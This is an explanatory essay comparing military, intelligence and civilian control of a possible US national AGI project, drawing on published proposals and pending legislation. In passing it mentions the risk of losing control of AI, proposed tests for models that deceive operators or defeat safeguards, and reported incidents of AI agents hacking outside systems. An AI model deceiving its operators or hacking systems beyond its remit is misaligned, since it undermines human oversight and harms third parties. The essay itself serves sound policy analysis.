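# Military, Intelligence or Civilian Control of a National AI Project

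## What a national AI project is and what controlling it means

A national AI project is a programme in which a government directs the development of the most capable AI systems, in its own laboratories or through companies under contract. At present, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these systems. They decide for themselves which models to train, whom to hire and when to release their models, while governments are mostly customers and, to varying degrees, regulators. Under a national project, many of those decisions would fall to the defence ministry, an intelligence agency, a civilian department such as energy or commerce, or a body that joins several of these.

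The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and their successors. Proposed national projects usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

No government had publicly announced a centralised project of this kind by late 2026. On 30 October Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still urging the United States to take over its AI companies. In November the Justice Department set up a task force on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The attorney general said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*). The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, a programme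 of over $5 billion according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research. These public sources would not reveal a secret project.

### The forms it could take

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses the most centralised case, in which the US government gathers AGI development into a single project under its direct control. In the "US National Project" described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the government races to build advanced AI and also tries to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher judge that such a project would carry a lower risk of malicious misuse than a "Light-Touch" world much like today's, but higher risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate the risk of losing control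 of the AI itself as high in both. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want an international halt instead.

The simplest form of a national AI project is a government laboratory, where the state owns the computers, pays the researchers and keeps the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Contractors run nearly all of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories under federal supervision, so even in this form a university or company would probably manage the staff on the government's behalf.

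The government could also leave the companies in place and hire them, much as it buys aircraft and submarines. Each company would keep its shareholders and employees, while officials would specify what it builds, pay for it and inspect the result. Existing AI contracts fall well short of that. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026 that the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) could use its models on classified networks. A software developer then asked whether such contracts would oblige OpenAI to give the department access to an AGI if it built one. Katrina Mulligan, who heads the company's national security partnerships, said they would not, and that for now "We control which models we deploy", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize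 AI*. The department had bought the use of a product, whereas a national project would need a contract under which officials decide what to train.

If the companies refused to sign, or if the government wanted their researchers and computers under one roof, it could try to force a merger. The obvious tool is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the act also gives the president authority over the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government directed the advanced chips to a single project, it would in effect ban frontier training runs everywhere else, and the companies would have little choice but to join, even though the government had not taken their shares. She writes that a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but that its feasibility is disputed,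 especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, a threat that *Fortune*, as cited by Slashdot, described as "a sort of soft nationalization". Barnett and Scher list how a project would absorb other developers, at home or abroad, as an unanswered research question.

Outright nationalisation means that the state takes ownership. Ackerman argues for it on the grounds that oligarchs should not hold a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against it, saying that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always on the same grounds of safety, security or jobs. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an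 End?*, thinks seizure is unlikely in most democracies. Nationalisation would also be difficult in practice because Google, Microsoft and Meta each have a market value above $1 trillion and have tied their AI work closely to the rest of their businesses. The state would have to buy a whole company or separate its AI work from the rest.

Kalash also uses "nationalisation" in a wider sense, which begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes. By this definition it is already under way. Washington has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of itself. The small, non-voting holdings that Kalash suggests would bring in money but no power to direct the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stronger measure, a one-time 50 per cent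 tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. As *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* describes the plan, the government would use its voting shares and board seats to stop decisions that could harm the public. A government can also direct a company without owning it. In 2008 US regulators took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their shares.

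A better test of control than ownership is whether the government can make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the system. A joint venture in which officials hold half the votes meets this test, but today's regulation does not.

### What the choice of agency settles

Once a government directs the work, the agency in charge acquires a set of powers. In the United States they would look roughly like this:

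- It appoints the project's head, or advises the president on the appointment. A defence secretary can pick a serving officer, where an energy secretary would more likely turn to a laboratory director or an executive.
- It pays, out of its own budget. The public sees very little of money that passes through the intelligence budget, because the government publishes the yearly total and not much else.
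- It sets the secrecy rules and, through them, many of the hiring rules. Classification restricts information to people who have a security clearance and a need to know it, so a decision to classify a line of research is also a decision about who may work on it. The Energy Department administers a separate regime, Restricted Data, for nuclear weapons information, which is secret by statute from the moment it exists without anyone having to classify it.
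- It gives the orders: which model to train next, how fast, and for what use. Serving officers must obey lawful orders. A contractor's researchers work to a contract and can resign.
- It can halt the work, or decline to.
- It largely determines which legislators hear about the project. Defence programmes go to the armed services committees of the House and Senate and intelligence programmes to the two intelligence committees, which do much of their work behind closed doors. Civilian research goes to the science and energy committees.

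Different bodies can hold these powers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of a new model, or wider permissions for an existing one, so that the power to halt would not depend on a department's goodwill. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

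Her model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system from 1959 that carries critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one. According to the most detailed public account, from 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-making agency, could send it to its final recipients. An intelligence agency could similarly run the warning system for a project that belongs to another department.

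### Two meanings of "civilian"

The phrase "civilian control" can mean two things. Civilian control of the military means that elected and appointed civilians command the armed forces. This is true of the Defense Department, where the secretary answers to the president, and it would be true of an AI project there, so civilian control in this sense gives no reason to prefer one department over another. Civilian departmental control is narrower and means that a department outside defence and intelligence runs the project, even if some of the work is military. The alternatives are defence control, in which the budget, staff rules and orders run through the defence ministry, and intelligence control, in which an intelligence agency or the official who heads the intelligence agencies runs the project.

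Real institutions fit these labels badly. The US Energy Department is civilian but builds the country's nuclear warheads, through a semi-autonomous branch called the National Nuclear Security Administration. The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department, so a project there would be under intelligence and defence control at once. In Britain, by contrast, the Ministry of Defence owns the Atomic Weapons Establishment, while GCHQ, the NSA's counterpart, answers to the Foreign Secretary. A department's name is weak evidence of how it would treat an AI project, and the powers listed above are a better guide.

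### The 2024 proposal

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in an essay that the US government would organise a race to AGI. The idea reached Congress that November in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, and the present debate dates largely from then. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The report defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition covers much of what other writers call superintelligence.

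Under the recommendation, Congress would give "the executive branch" broad multiyear contracting authority and associated funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress would also direct the defence secretary to assign a "DX" rating to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the higher of two grades in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which determines whose orders a supplier must fill first, so the secretary's role would be to give the project priority for chips and equipment.

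That is a supporting role. The commissioners' recommendation names no lead agency, budget or timetable, and "the executive branch" includes the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA. The comparison with the Manhattan Project does not show who should lead either, since the army ran the wartime bomb programme and Congress then handed the work to civilians. The text does suggest that the money would go to existing companies under contract, and it does not mention a new government laboratory.

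### How likely a project is

History offers a rough base rate. Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023, among them the automobile, the digital computer, the laser and the first synthetic virus. An exploratory count from that unpublished list, with some adjustments, asks how often the US government, alone or jointly, could take at least half of the important decisions. (The fractions arise where several parties developed a technology.)

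| Technologies | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing over about $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The higher rows seem the closer comparison, because frontier AI is expensive and the United States treats China as a rival. A scenario with ten years of US-Chinese cold war gives about 30 per cent, and a peaceful one about 20. These figures are only rough guides. Three cases out of eight is a tiny sample, the list omits obvious candidates such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a base rate leaves out everything particular to AI, including the lead that private companies now have. That lead also matters for the form a project takes. Government employees finished about six of the 7.7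 government-controlled technologies and contractors fewer than two, but the people who know how to build frontier models mostly work for companies. A project that kept them there would follow the less common historical pattern of relying on contractors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on X on 28 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon agreement, and many of them touched on nationalisation. Kahn reported on 2 March that Altman had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that he added, "It doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory." Altman was defending an unpopular contract at the time. Slashdot quotes the chief executive of Palantir, a large defence software contractor, warning that the government would nationalise Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took away white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military.

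## The case for defence and intelligence agencies

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for a project under the security agencies in *The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the project to exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. Although he wrote that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive", he also argued that the government should step in. His argument has five premises: superintelligence would be a decisive weapon; rivals will try to steal or sabotage it; only security agencies can stop them; such a weapon needs a single, tested chain of command; and its leaders will face decisions as urgent as those in war.

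### The five premises

Aschenbrenner puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons rather than the internet. He writes that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of months could decide a war. Mark Beall, who used to work in the Pentagon, said in a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), that AGI could bring a "decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage", and that this belief might tempt governments to strike first.

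Military importance alone would not justify a government project. Every army depends on electricity, steel and computing, and governments buy most of these from private companies, keeping only the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber. If a frontier model is a general input of this kind, and becomes a weapon only when someone adds military data and tools, then the government could protect the data and tools without taking over the labs. Aschenbrenner instead describes stolen model weights as "literally a copy of superintelligence", which would leave the thief little to add. Much of the disagreement about his argument is over which of these views is right. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

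On theft, Aschenbrenner writes that the private labs "might as well be directly delivering superintelligence to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The same essay forecasts that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the party within 12 to 24 months, as quoted by Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast, since a thief would want to keep a successful theft secret.

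He thinks it is "probably impossible" for a private company to withstand Chinese intelligence once the weights become its top priority. The defences he has in mind are extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a secure facility for handling secrets), limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for the data centres. He thinks security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary. But he says the labs will need "extensive cooperation from the US intelligence community", which is weaker than that conclusion because a company could receive such cooperation without handing over control.

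On command, he argues that it would be dangerous to leave superintelligence to a chief executive, which he compares to giving Elon Musk the nuclear arsenal. Courts, the constitution and officers' refusal to obey illegal orders have long restrained the US government. Special governance arrangements at AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days.

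However, the government's record is mostly in controlling the use of weapons, which is a separate job from developing them. The president decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon and the armed forces carry out the order, but the Energy Department's laboratories design the warhead. So someone could want superintelligence under the president's command without wanting the Pentagon to build it. The government also starts with less knowledge of AI than it had of the atomic bomb, because companies did the work on AI first. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that Washington initiated and oversaw the whole bomb project and understood the science involved.

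The last premise concerns speed. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up with a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and writes that managing it will be "more like fighting a war". In his example, safety measurements on a new model look ambiguous, and the project's leaders are considering a three-month delay to the next training run when an intelligence report arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He argues that competing companies would feel pressure to skip the delay, whereas a unified project could choose to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He is not confident that a government project would handle this competently, only that companies would do worse. The example supports having one well-informed person in charge, but it doesn't help decide whether that person should be a defence secretary, an energy secretary or someone in the White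 House.

### A defence project built by contractors

Aschenbrenner insists that the work will be "integrally a defense project", even if it stays nominally private. He doesn't think the military would have to employ the researchers, though he allows that it might. The Pentagon could instead work with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government would set up a joint venture, through defence contracts or something similar. The labs would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

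He also uses Boeing as his model for what comes afterwards. The company built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Similarly, he expects the firms in the joint venture to sell civilian AI once the most dangerous period has passed, while the government keeps the military uses.

The comparison fits badly in one respect. Boeing delivers an aircraft and an air force crew then flies it, but the people who trained a frontier model would probably keep retraining, adjusting and running it, so the contractor's staff would handle the weapon every day. Aschenbrenner concedes part of this in a footnote. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and by that standard his plan is "unprecedentedly privatized". The plan is therefore in tension with his demand for a single government chain of command,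 unless the contracts specify who may give the system instructions.

He says little about oversight. In another footnote, he notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that key officials should need Senate confirmation this time. Confirmation would be a real check, but it doesn't favour any department, because the Senate already confirms the secretaries of defence and energy and the director of national intelligence. On how checks and balances would work, or what a sane chain of command would look like, he admits that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out". This is a large gap, since the need for a sane chain of command is one of his main reasons for wanting the project.

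His political forecast has not yet come true. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by 21 May 2026, the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Dubach calls the verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027–28 or later. Aschenbrenner has also become an investor. In a biography published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he wrote that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and by October 2025 *Fortune* (2025) was reporting on his $1.5 billion hedge fund. He therefore has a financial stake in how seriously people take AGI. That is a good reason to check his forecasts against events, but it doesn't make his reasoning about command any better or worse.

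### Gladstone AI's choice of the Energy Department

Gladstone AI, an AI and national security firm, accepted most of these premises but reached a different conclusion about who should lead. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. One former cyber intelligence operator told them that superintelligence will "be a weapon for all intents and purposes". The Harrises also believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs.

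Yet after talking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, they concluded that if one department oversees the project, "it will probably have to be the Department of Energy". The department has run supercomputers for years, though it has limited experience with the kind that trains modern AI. It also has expertise in infrastructure, security, nuclear non-proliferation and energy, and it can sustain larger projects than DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, can. DARPA would support the project, along with the military's Cyber Command, the NSA and the CIA.

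Under Harris and Harris's proposal, even the Energy Department would not run the work from day to day. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside government, thought the state would do that badly because frontier AI moves too fast. The proposal therefore leaves the technical work to a public-private partnership with the labs. Officials would supervise it at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI itself, and the integrity of the chain of command. The department could sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centres to oversee the project. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how many favoured Energy or why they passed over the Pentagon. Still, the group's choice of Energy over a security agency is somewhat surprising, given how many of its members were security professionals.

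The chapter on command uses the nuclear system as its model. Harris and Harris write that in some circumstances base commanders or similar officers have delegated authority to begin a nuclear launch, with extra checks on them, although it is commonly believed that only the president can. An AI project could delegate some decisions in the same way. Cyber operators might make a narrow set of decisions on the spot, while others would go up to someone with more democratic accountability. Major decisions would need independent approval from several people, though Harris and Harris don't specify how many, or which decisions count as major.

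The nuclear model is less useful for controlling how people use the AI itself. An officer in charge of a nuclear weapon has few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, so codes and keys can guard them. But someone instructing a superintelligent system can ask for almost anything. Harris and Harris say the project would need some way to validate those instructions, but they don't have one. They also suggest that once a model becomes persuasive enough, no member of the team should be able to query it alone.

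Other proposals are more ordinary. The overseers would talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on managers' reports, and staff would have both whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. A full-time official with technical expertise would assess the risk of losing control of the AI, report directly to the project's leadership and have some authority over development. The project would also need to be able to halt after a serious security breach, after evidence that superintelligence would be too hard to control, or when oversight was close to failing. Harris and Harris want all this in place before anyone needs it, though they admit that checks take time and that secrecy keeps the group in charge small. Almost none of these measures depend on which department leads the project.

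### What defence would bring

The case for the defence department in particular is that it has the largest procurement budget of any US department, long experience with complex contracts, and bases with guards and engineers. The armed forces would also have to respond if a rival attacked a data centre. Beall wants the military to plan for special forces raids, hypersonic missile strikes and the assassination of leading researchers.

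The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, turned this into a plan in a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. It proposes an AGI computing cluster on a military installation in the Washington region, under a general. The think tank argues that rapid permitting and military engineers would speed up construction, and that the government would have ready access to the resulting systems. The model is Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme of 2020. That precedent only partly supports military control, because the general in charge of operations worked alongside a scientific head from the drug industry, and companies made the vaccines. The plan also puts the general under the president's "AI czar", so the Pentagon would not make the final decisions.

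In the Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and the think-tank scholar Benjamin Jensen want the army to create the conditions for AI research, but they don't ask for command over it. They call the army a "prime integrator" of science and defence. Working with the Energy Department, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and industry, it would speed up contracts, send reservists to help build data centres and power plants, and form security teams of counterintelligence agents, signals analysts and cyber specialists. Kwon and Jensen describe the army's part in the first Manhattan Project as an "enabling role". That rather understates it, because by their own account General Leslie Groves's organisation administered the design, construction and operation of the sites.

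Beall names no lead agency. He wants classified government tests of dangerous capabilities, and would consider nationalisation if AGI development threatened the constitutional order. He also favours a "grand bargain" with China. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate writing for the Alexander Hamilton Society, would give the scientific core to the Energy Department through its Genesis Mission. He would build an industry consortium around it, with companies holding a majority of the board seats. Independent auditors and the Defense Department would provide oversight.

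Pham's closest precedent is SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip companies set up in the 1980s. The firms and the Pentagon, through DARPA, each paid half of its $200 million annual budget, but the firms decided what to research. So the Pentagon can spend heavily on a technology without running the work.

A big defence budget would matter less to the choice of department if private investors shared the cost of a national AI project. Harris and Harris put the big data centre companies' expected spending for 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of all US federal discretionary spending, and think a national project would cost significantly more per year. They propose that private investors keep paying for improvements in capability, in return for a share of the profits, while the government pays for security, control of the AI and oversight.

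### What intelligence would bring

Intelligence agencies offer counter-espionage and knowledge of rivals. Harris and Harris argue that walls and guards won't be enough, so a project needs a counterintelligence team that hunts for spies and disrupts hostile operations from the start. Some of the security knowledge a project needs is also secret. For example, an attacker can work out what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions. The standards for preventing this are classified, so the data centre's designers would have to work with the agencies.

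Knowledge of rivals' progress directly affects safety. In Aschenbrenner's example, a three-month delay is reasonable if China is a year behind but much harder to defend if it is a week behind. Harris and Harris go further, arguing that good enough intelligence on Chinese progress might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence at all if it seemed unlikely that anyone could control it.

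In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force, which lends some support to this side of the argument. Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high," and pointed to the dangers from adversaries, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). But Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force coordinates policy and will not be a research laboratory, so his appointment is weak evidence that an intelligence chief should run one. Il Giornale's Italian commentary *Trump, mossa strategica* sees the appointment as a decision to treat superintelligence as a matter of strategic power, and adds that even talks with Beijing help Washington to measure Chinese models.

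### From help to command

If rivals are as determined as Aschenbrenner believes, the project will need the security agencies' help. That justifies putting them in charge only if they can't help effectively without giving the orders, and there are clear counterexamples. The Pentagon's security agency vets employees of private defence contractors and inspects their sites, while company managers run the work. The FBI leads the hunt for foreign spies inside the United States, but none of these proposals would put it in charge of superintelligence.

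A decent reply is that security rules slow researchers down, and a project head in a hurry may ignore an adviser who has no power. Aschenbrenner has some experience of this. While at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo criticising its security, and the company later fired him, allegedly for leaking. But the adviser needs only a veto, which is much less power than command of the project. Congress could let a security agency bar a person from the project or close an unsafe building while another department decides which models to train.

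Urgency is a stronger reason to unite these powers, because a decision that must pass through three departments may come too late. But it also makes it risky to let one agency both run the project and estimate how close the rival is, since a frightening estimate would bring the agency money and permission to skip delays. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet missile force than the CIA did. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

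## The case for a civilian department

The case for a civilian department begins with the uses of superintelligence outside war. Chessen and Martell (2025) write in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI will be less like a "wonder weapon" than a general-purpose technology, valuable in countless fields. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so this view has some support among people who know the military uses well.

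Chessen and Martell think the United States will gain more from applying AI well across the economy than from merely inventing it. A national project should therefore help doctors, teachers and small businesses use AI, perhaps through local offices like those that advise farmers. Their model is the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian-led. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, so a civilian project need not be small.

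This argument supports civilian uses of AI more clearly than civilian control. The US military runs GPS, for example, and anyone with a phone can use it. The argument may also weaken the case for any government project, since companies might build AI without one if most of its uses are civilian. Chessen and Martell reply that private investors heavily favor generative AI, so public money should support other technical approaches. They also want the government to invest in safety research and in data on how experts solve real problems.

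An agency's mission also affects what it builds. The US Navy developed the pressurised-water reactor to drive submarines, and the design became the most common type in civilian power stations, partly because the navy had already paid for much of its development. Similarly, a defence ministry might train its models to break into networks and plan operations, while a health ministry would worry more about bad medical advice. This is a guess, since no such ministry has trained a frontier model, but officials tend to fund what their superiors and legislators ask about.

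Scientists need wider access than weapons designers do. A biologist wants to try a model on her own problem, publish the method and let others repeat it. Chessen and Martell add that knowledge of the underlying techniques has spread around the world since 2017, so trying to restrict it would probably fail and would slow American progress. But a very capable model could be dangerous in the wrong hands whichever department owned it. A partial solution is to let outside scientists use the model without giving them its weights, as many AI companies already do with their users, although the scientists then couldn't examine its internals.

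*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes building "Tool AI" for medicine, science and education, which would avoid much of this difficulty. It defines Tool AI as AI that does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. It suggests new forms of public and non-profit development, with security agencies helping to make the tools secure. A civilian department would suit such a programme well, but the programme would no longer be a race to AGI.

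Finally, Chessen and Martell fear that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as it came to distrust nuclear power. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public support because people associated it with bombs and invisible radiation. However, a civilian commission ran the American nuclear programme from 1947, and people still made that association. The commission also made the bombs, so the example suggests that the public cares more about the work itself than about which agency does it.

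### Poneman's argument for Energy

A civilian project would still have secrets to keep, and the Energy Department has more experience keeping them than any other civilian department. Daniel Poneman's *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* made the fullest case for the department in October 2024. Poneman was deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, then ran Centrus Energy, a uranium enrichment company, until 2023. His paper recommends building advanced nuclear reactors faster to power AI, which would help the industry he had just left.

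Poneman begins with the contractors who run the department's laboratories and could run an AI project's too. President Roosevelt's government could not build the atomic bomb by itself, so it hired companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide and supervised them. The Department of Energy still works this way. About 95,000 contractors staff its laboratories, and about 14,000 federal officials supervise them "(at least theoretically!)", he writes. A subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell manages Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, according to the acknowledgements in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by a Sandia employee.

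On secrecy, Poneman points to nearly 80 years of protecting nuclear information, beginning with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and says the habit is deeply ingrained in the contractors' culture. But long experience doesn't guarantee success. In 1999 a presidential advisory board titled its report on the department's security *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*.

The department also knows how to keep competing companies' secrets from each other. Idaho National Laboratory helps rival firms develop new reactors. It signs strict confidentiality agreements with each firm and assigns each a separate team of scientists, so that one firm's design doesn't reach another. Poneman thinks the laboratories could help AI companies in the same way, while giving them access to some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The department's experience with keeping secrets would be useful if the companies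 stayed separate, but it would matter much less in a merged project of the kind Aschenbrenner expects, where the researchers would have to share what they know.

His last argument is that Energy is the agency with the expertise and authority to supply data centres with electricity. He cites projections that they will use 9 per cent of US power by 2030, up from 4 per cent. But Energy has less authority than he suggests, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency, licenses commercial reactors, and state governments approve most other power plants. Energy could help most on its own land, where it can offer sites for data centres and generators.

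Under Poneman's proposal, the president would direct policy from the White House, and Energy would be a partner to the defence, diplomatic and intelligence agencies rather than the commander of a national project. He thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project breaks down "rather quickly" because companies already lead in AI. He admits that the department has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD plan new AI chips every year. His evidence shows that Energy could house and protect the work, but it is less clear whether the department could decide quickly what to build.

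### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want Energy to test the companies' models as well. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025, would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. No one could release or sell such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The largest companies could afford that minimum, which comes to $365 million a year, but the bill sets no maximum.

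The programme would offer classified tests in which experts try to defeat a model's safeguards, and would report the results to the model's developer. The tests would look for loss of control, attempts to deceive operators and risks of use by foreign adversaries. They would also cover damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, which a defence agency would be less likely to study. But the choice of department doesn't guarantee this breadth. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill described in KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, would also use Energy's laboratories but concentrate on nuclear dangers, such as a model producing sensitive nuclear information.

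The Senate bill would not let the secretary block a model for failing a test, so a developer that took part and supplied the information could still release it. Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a review on a specialist blog, makes a similar point but calls this a "de facto regulatory scheme" because companies would face penalties for refusing to cooperate. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding.

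The bill mentions nationalisation in one clause. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department would draw up the options, but the bill gives it no power to take over a company.

The clause on weights may matter more, because if the department requested them from every developer, it would have copies of all the leading American models, which is much of what a national project would need to begin. It could request only what the testing programme required, so it would presumably need new authority to develop the models further. Hawley and Blumenthal have chosen Energy for the testing but have not settled who should be in charge later. Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend a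 new agency, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed this as the latest action in June 2026. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, saying that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the letter on 15 September. It also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before the November elections.

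Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that wider Senate negotiations had also stalled. Democrats then won both chambers. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), they will have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they take over in 2027. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

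### Commerce, a science agency or a new department

Many legislators would rather give the powers to the Commerce Department, which contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI testing body, CAISI. In September 2026, senators were discussing a law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The committee handling Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also oversees Commerce, so it may be reluctant to choose the Energy Department.

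The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would let only Commerce act against a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge.

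These are powers to police private companies. To run a project, Commerce would need secure laboratories and a much larger technical staff. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress had not formally authorised CAISI by June 2026, when a draft House bill proposed $100 million a year for it. Poneman puts Energy's annual science budget at $8 billion, or 80 times that amount. If Commerce ran the project while remaining the main testing agency, it would be testing its own models.

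Commerce also has a duty to promote American business, which could conflict with security. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Of these, 225,000 were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The approvals are only modest evidence against Commerce, because the White House had already decided to allow sales of one of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, and another department would have faced the same pressure.

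A science agency would fit the Apollo model better. NASA has managed huge engineering contracts in public view, but its expertise is in space, and it would have to recruit most of its AI specialists. The National Science Foundation knows the universities well, but it mostly awards grants and does not run a network of secure laboratories. Either agency could more easily fund open research alongside a national project than build a frontier model and protect its weights from foreign spies.

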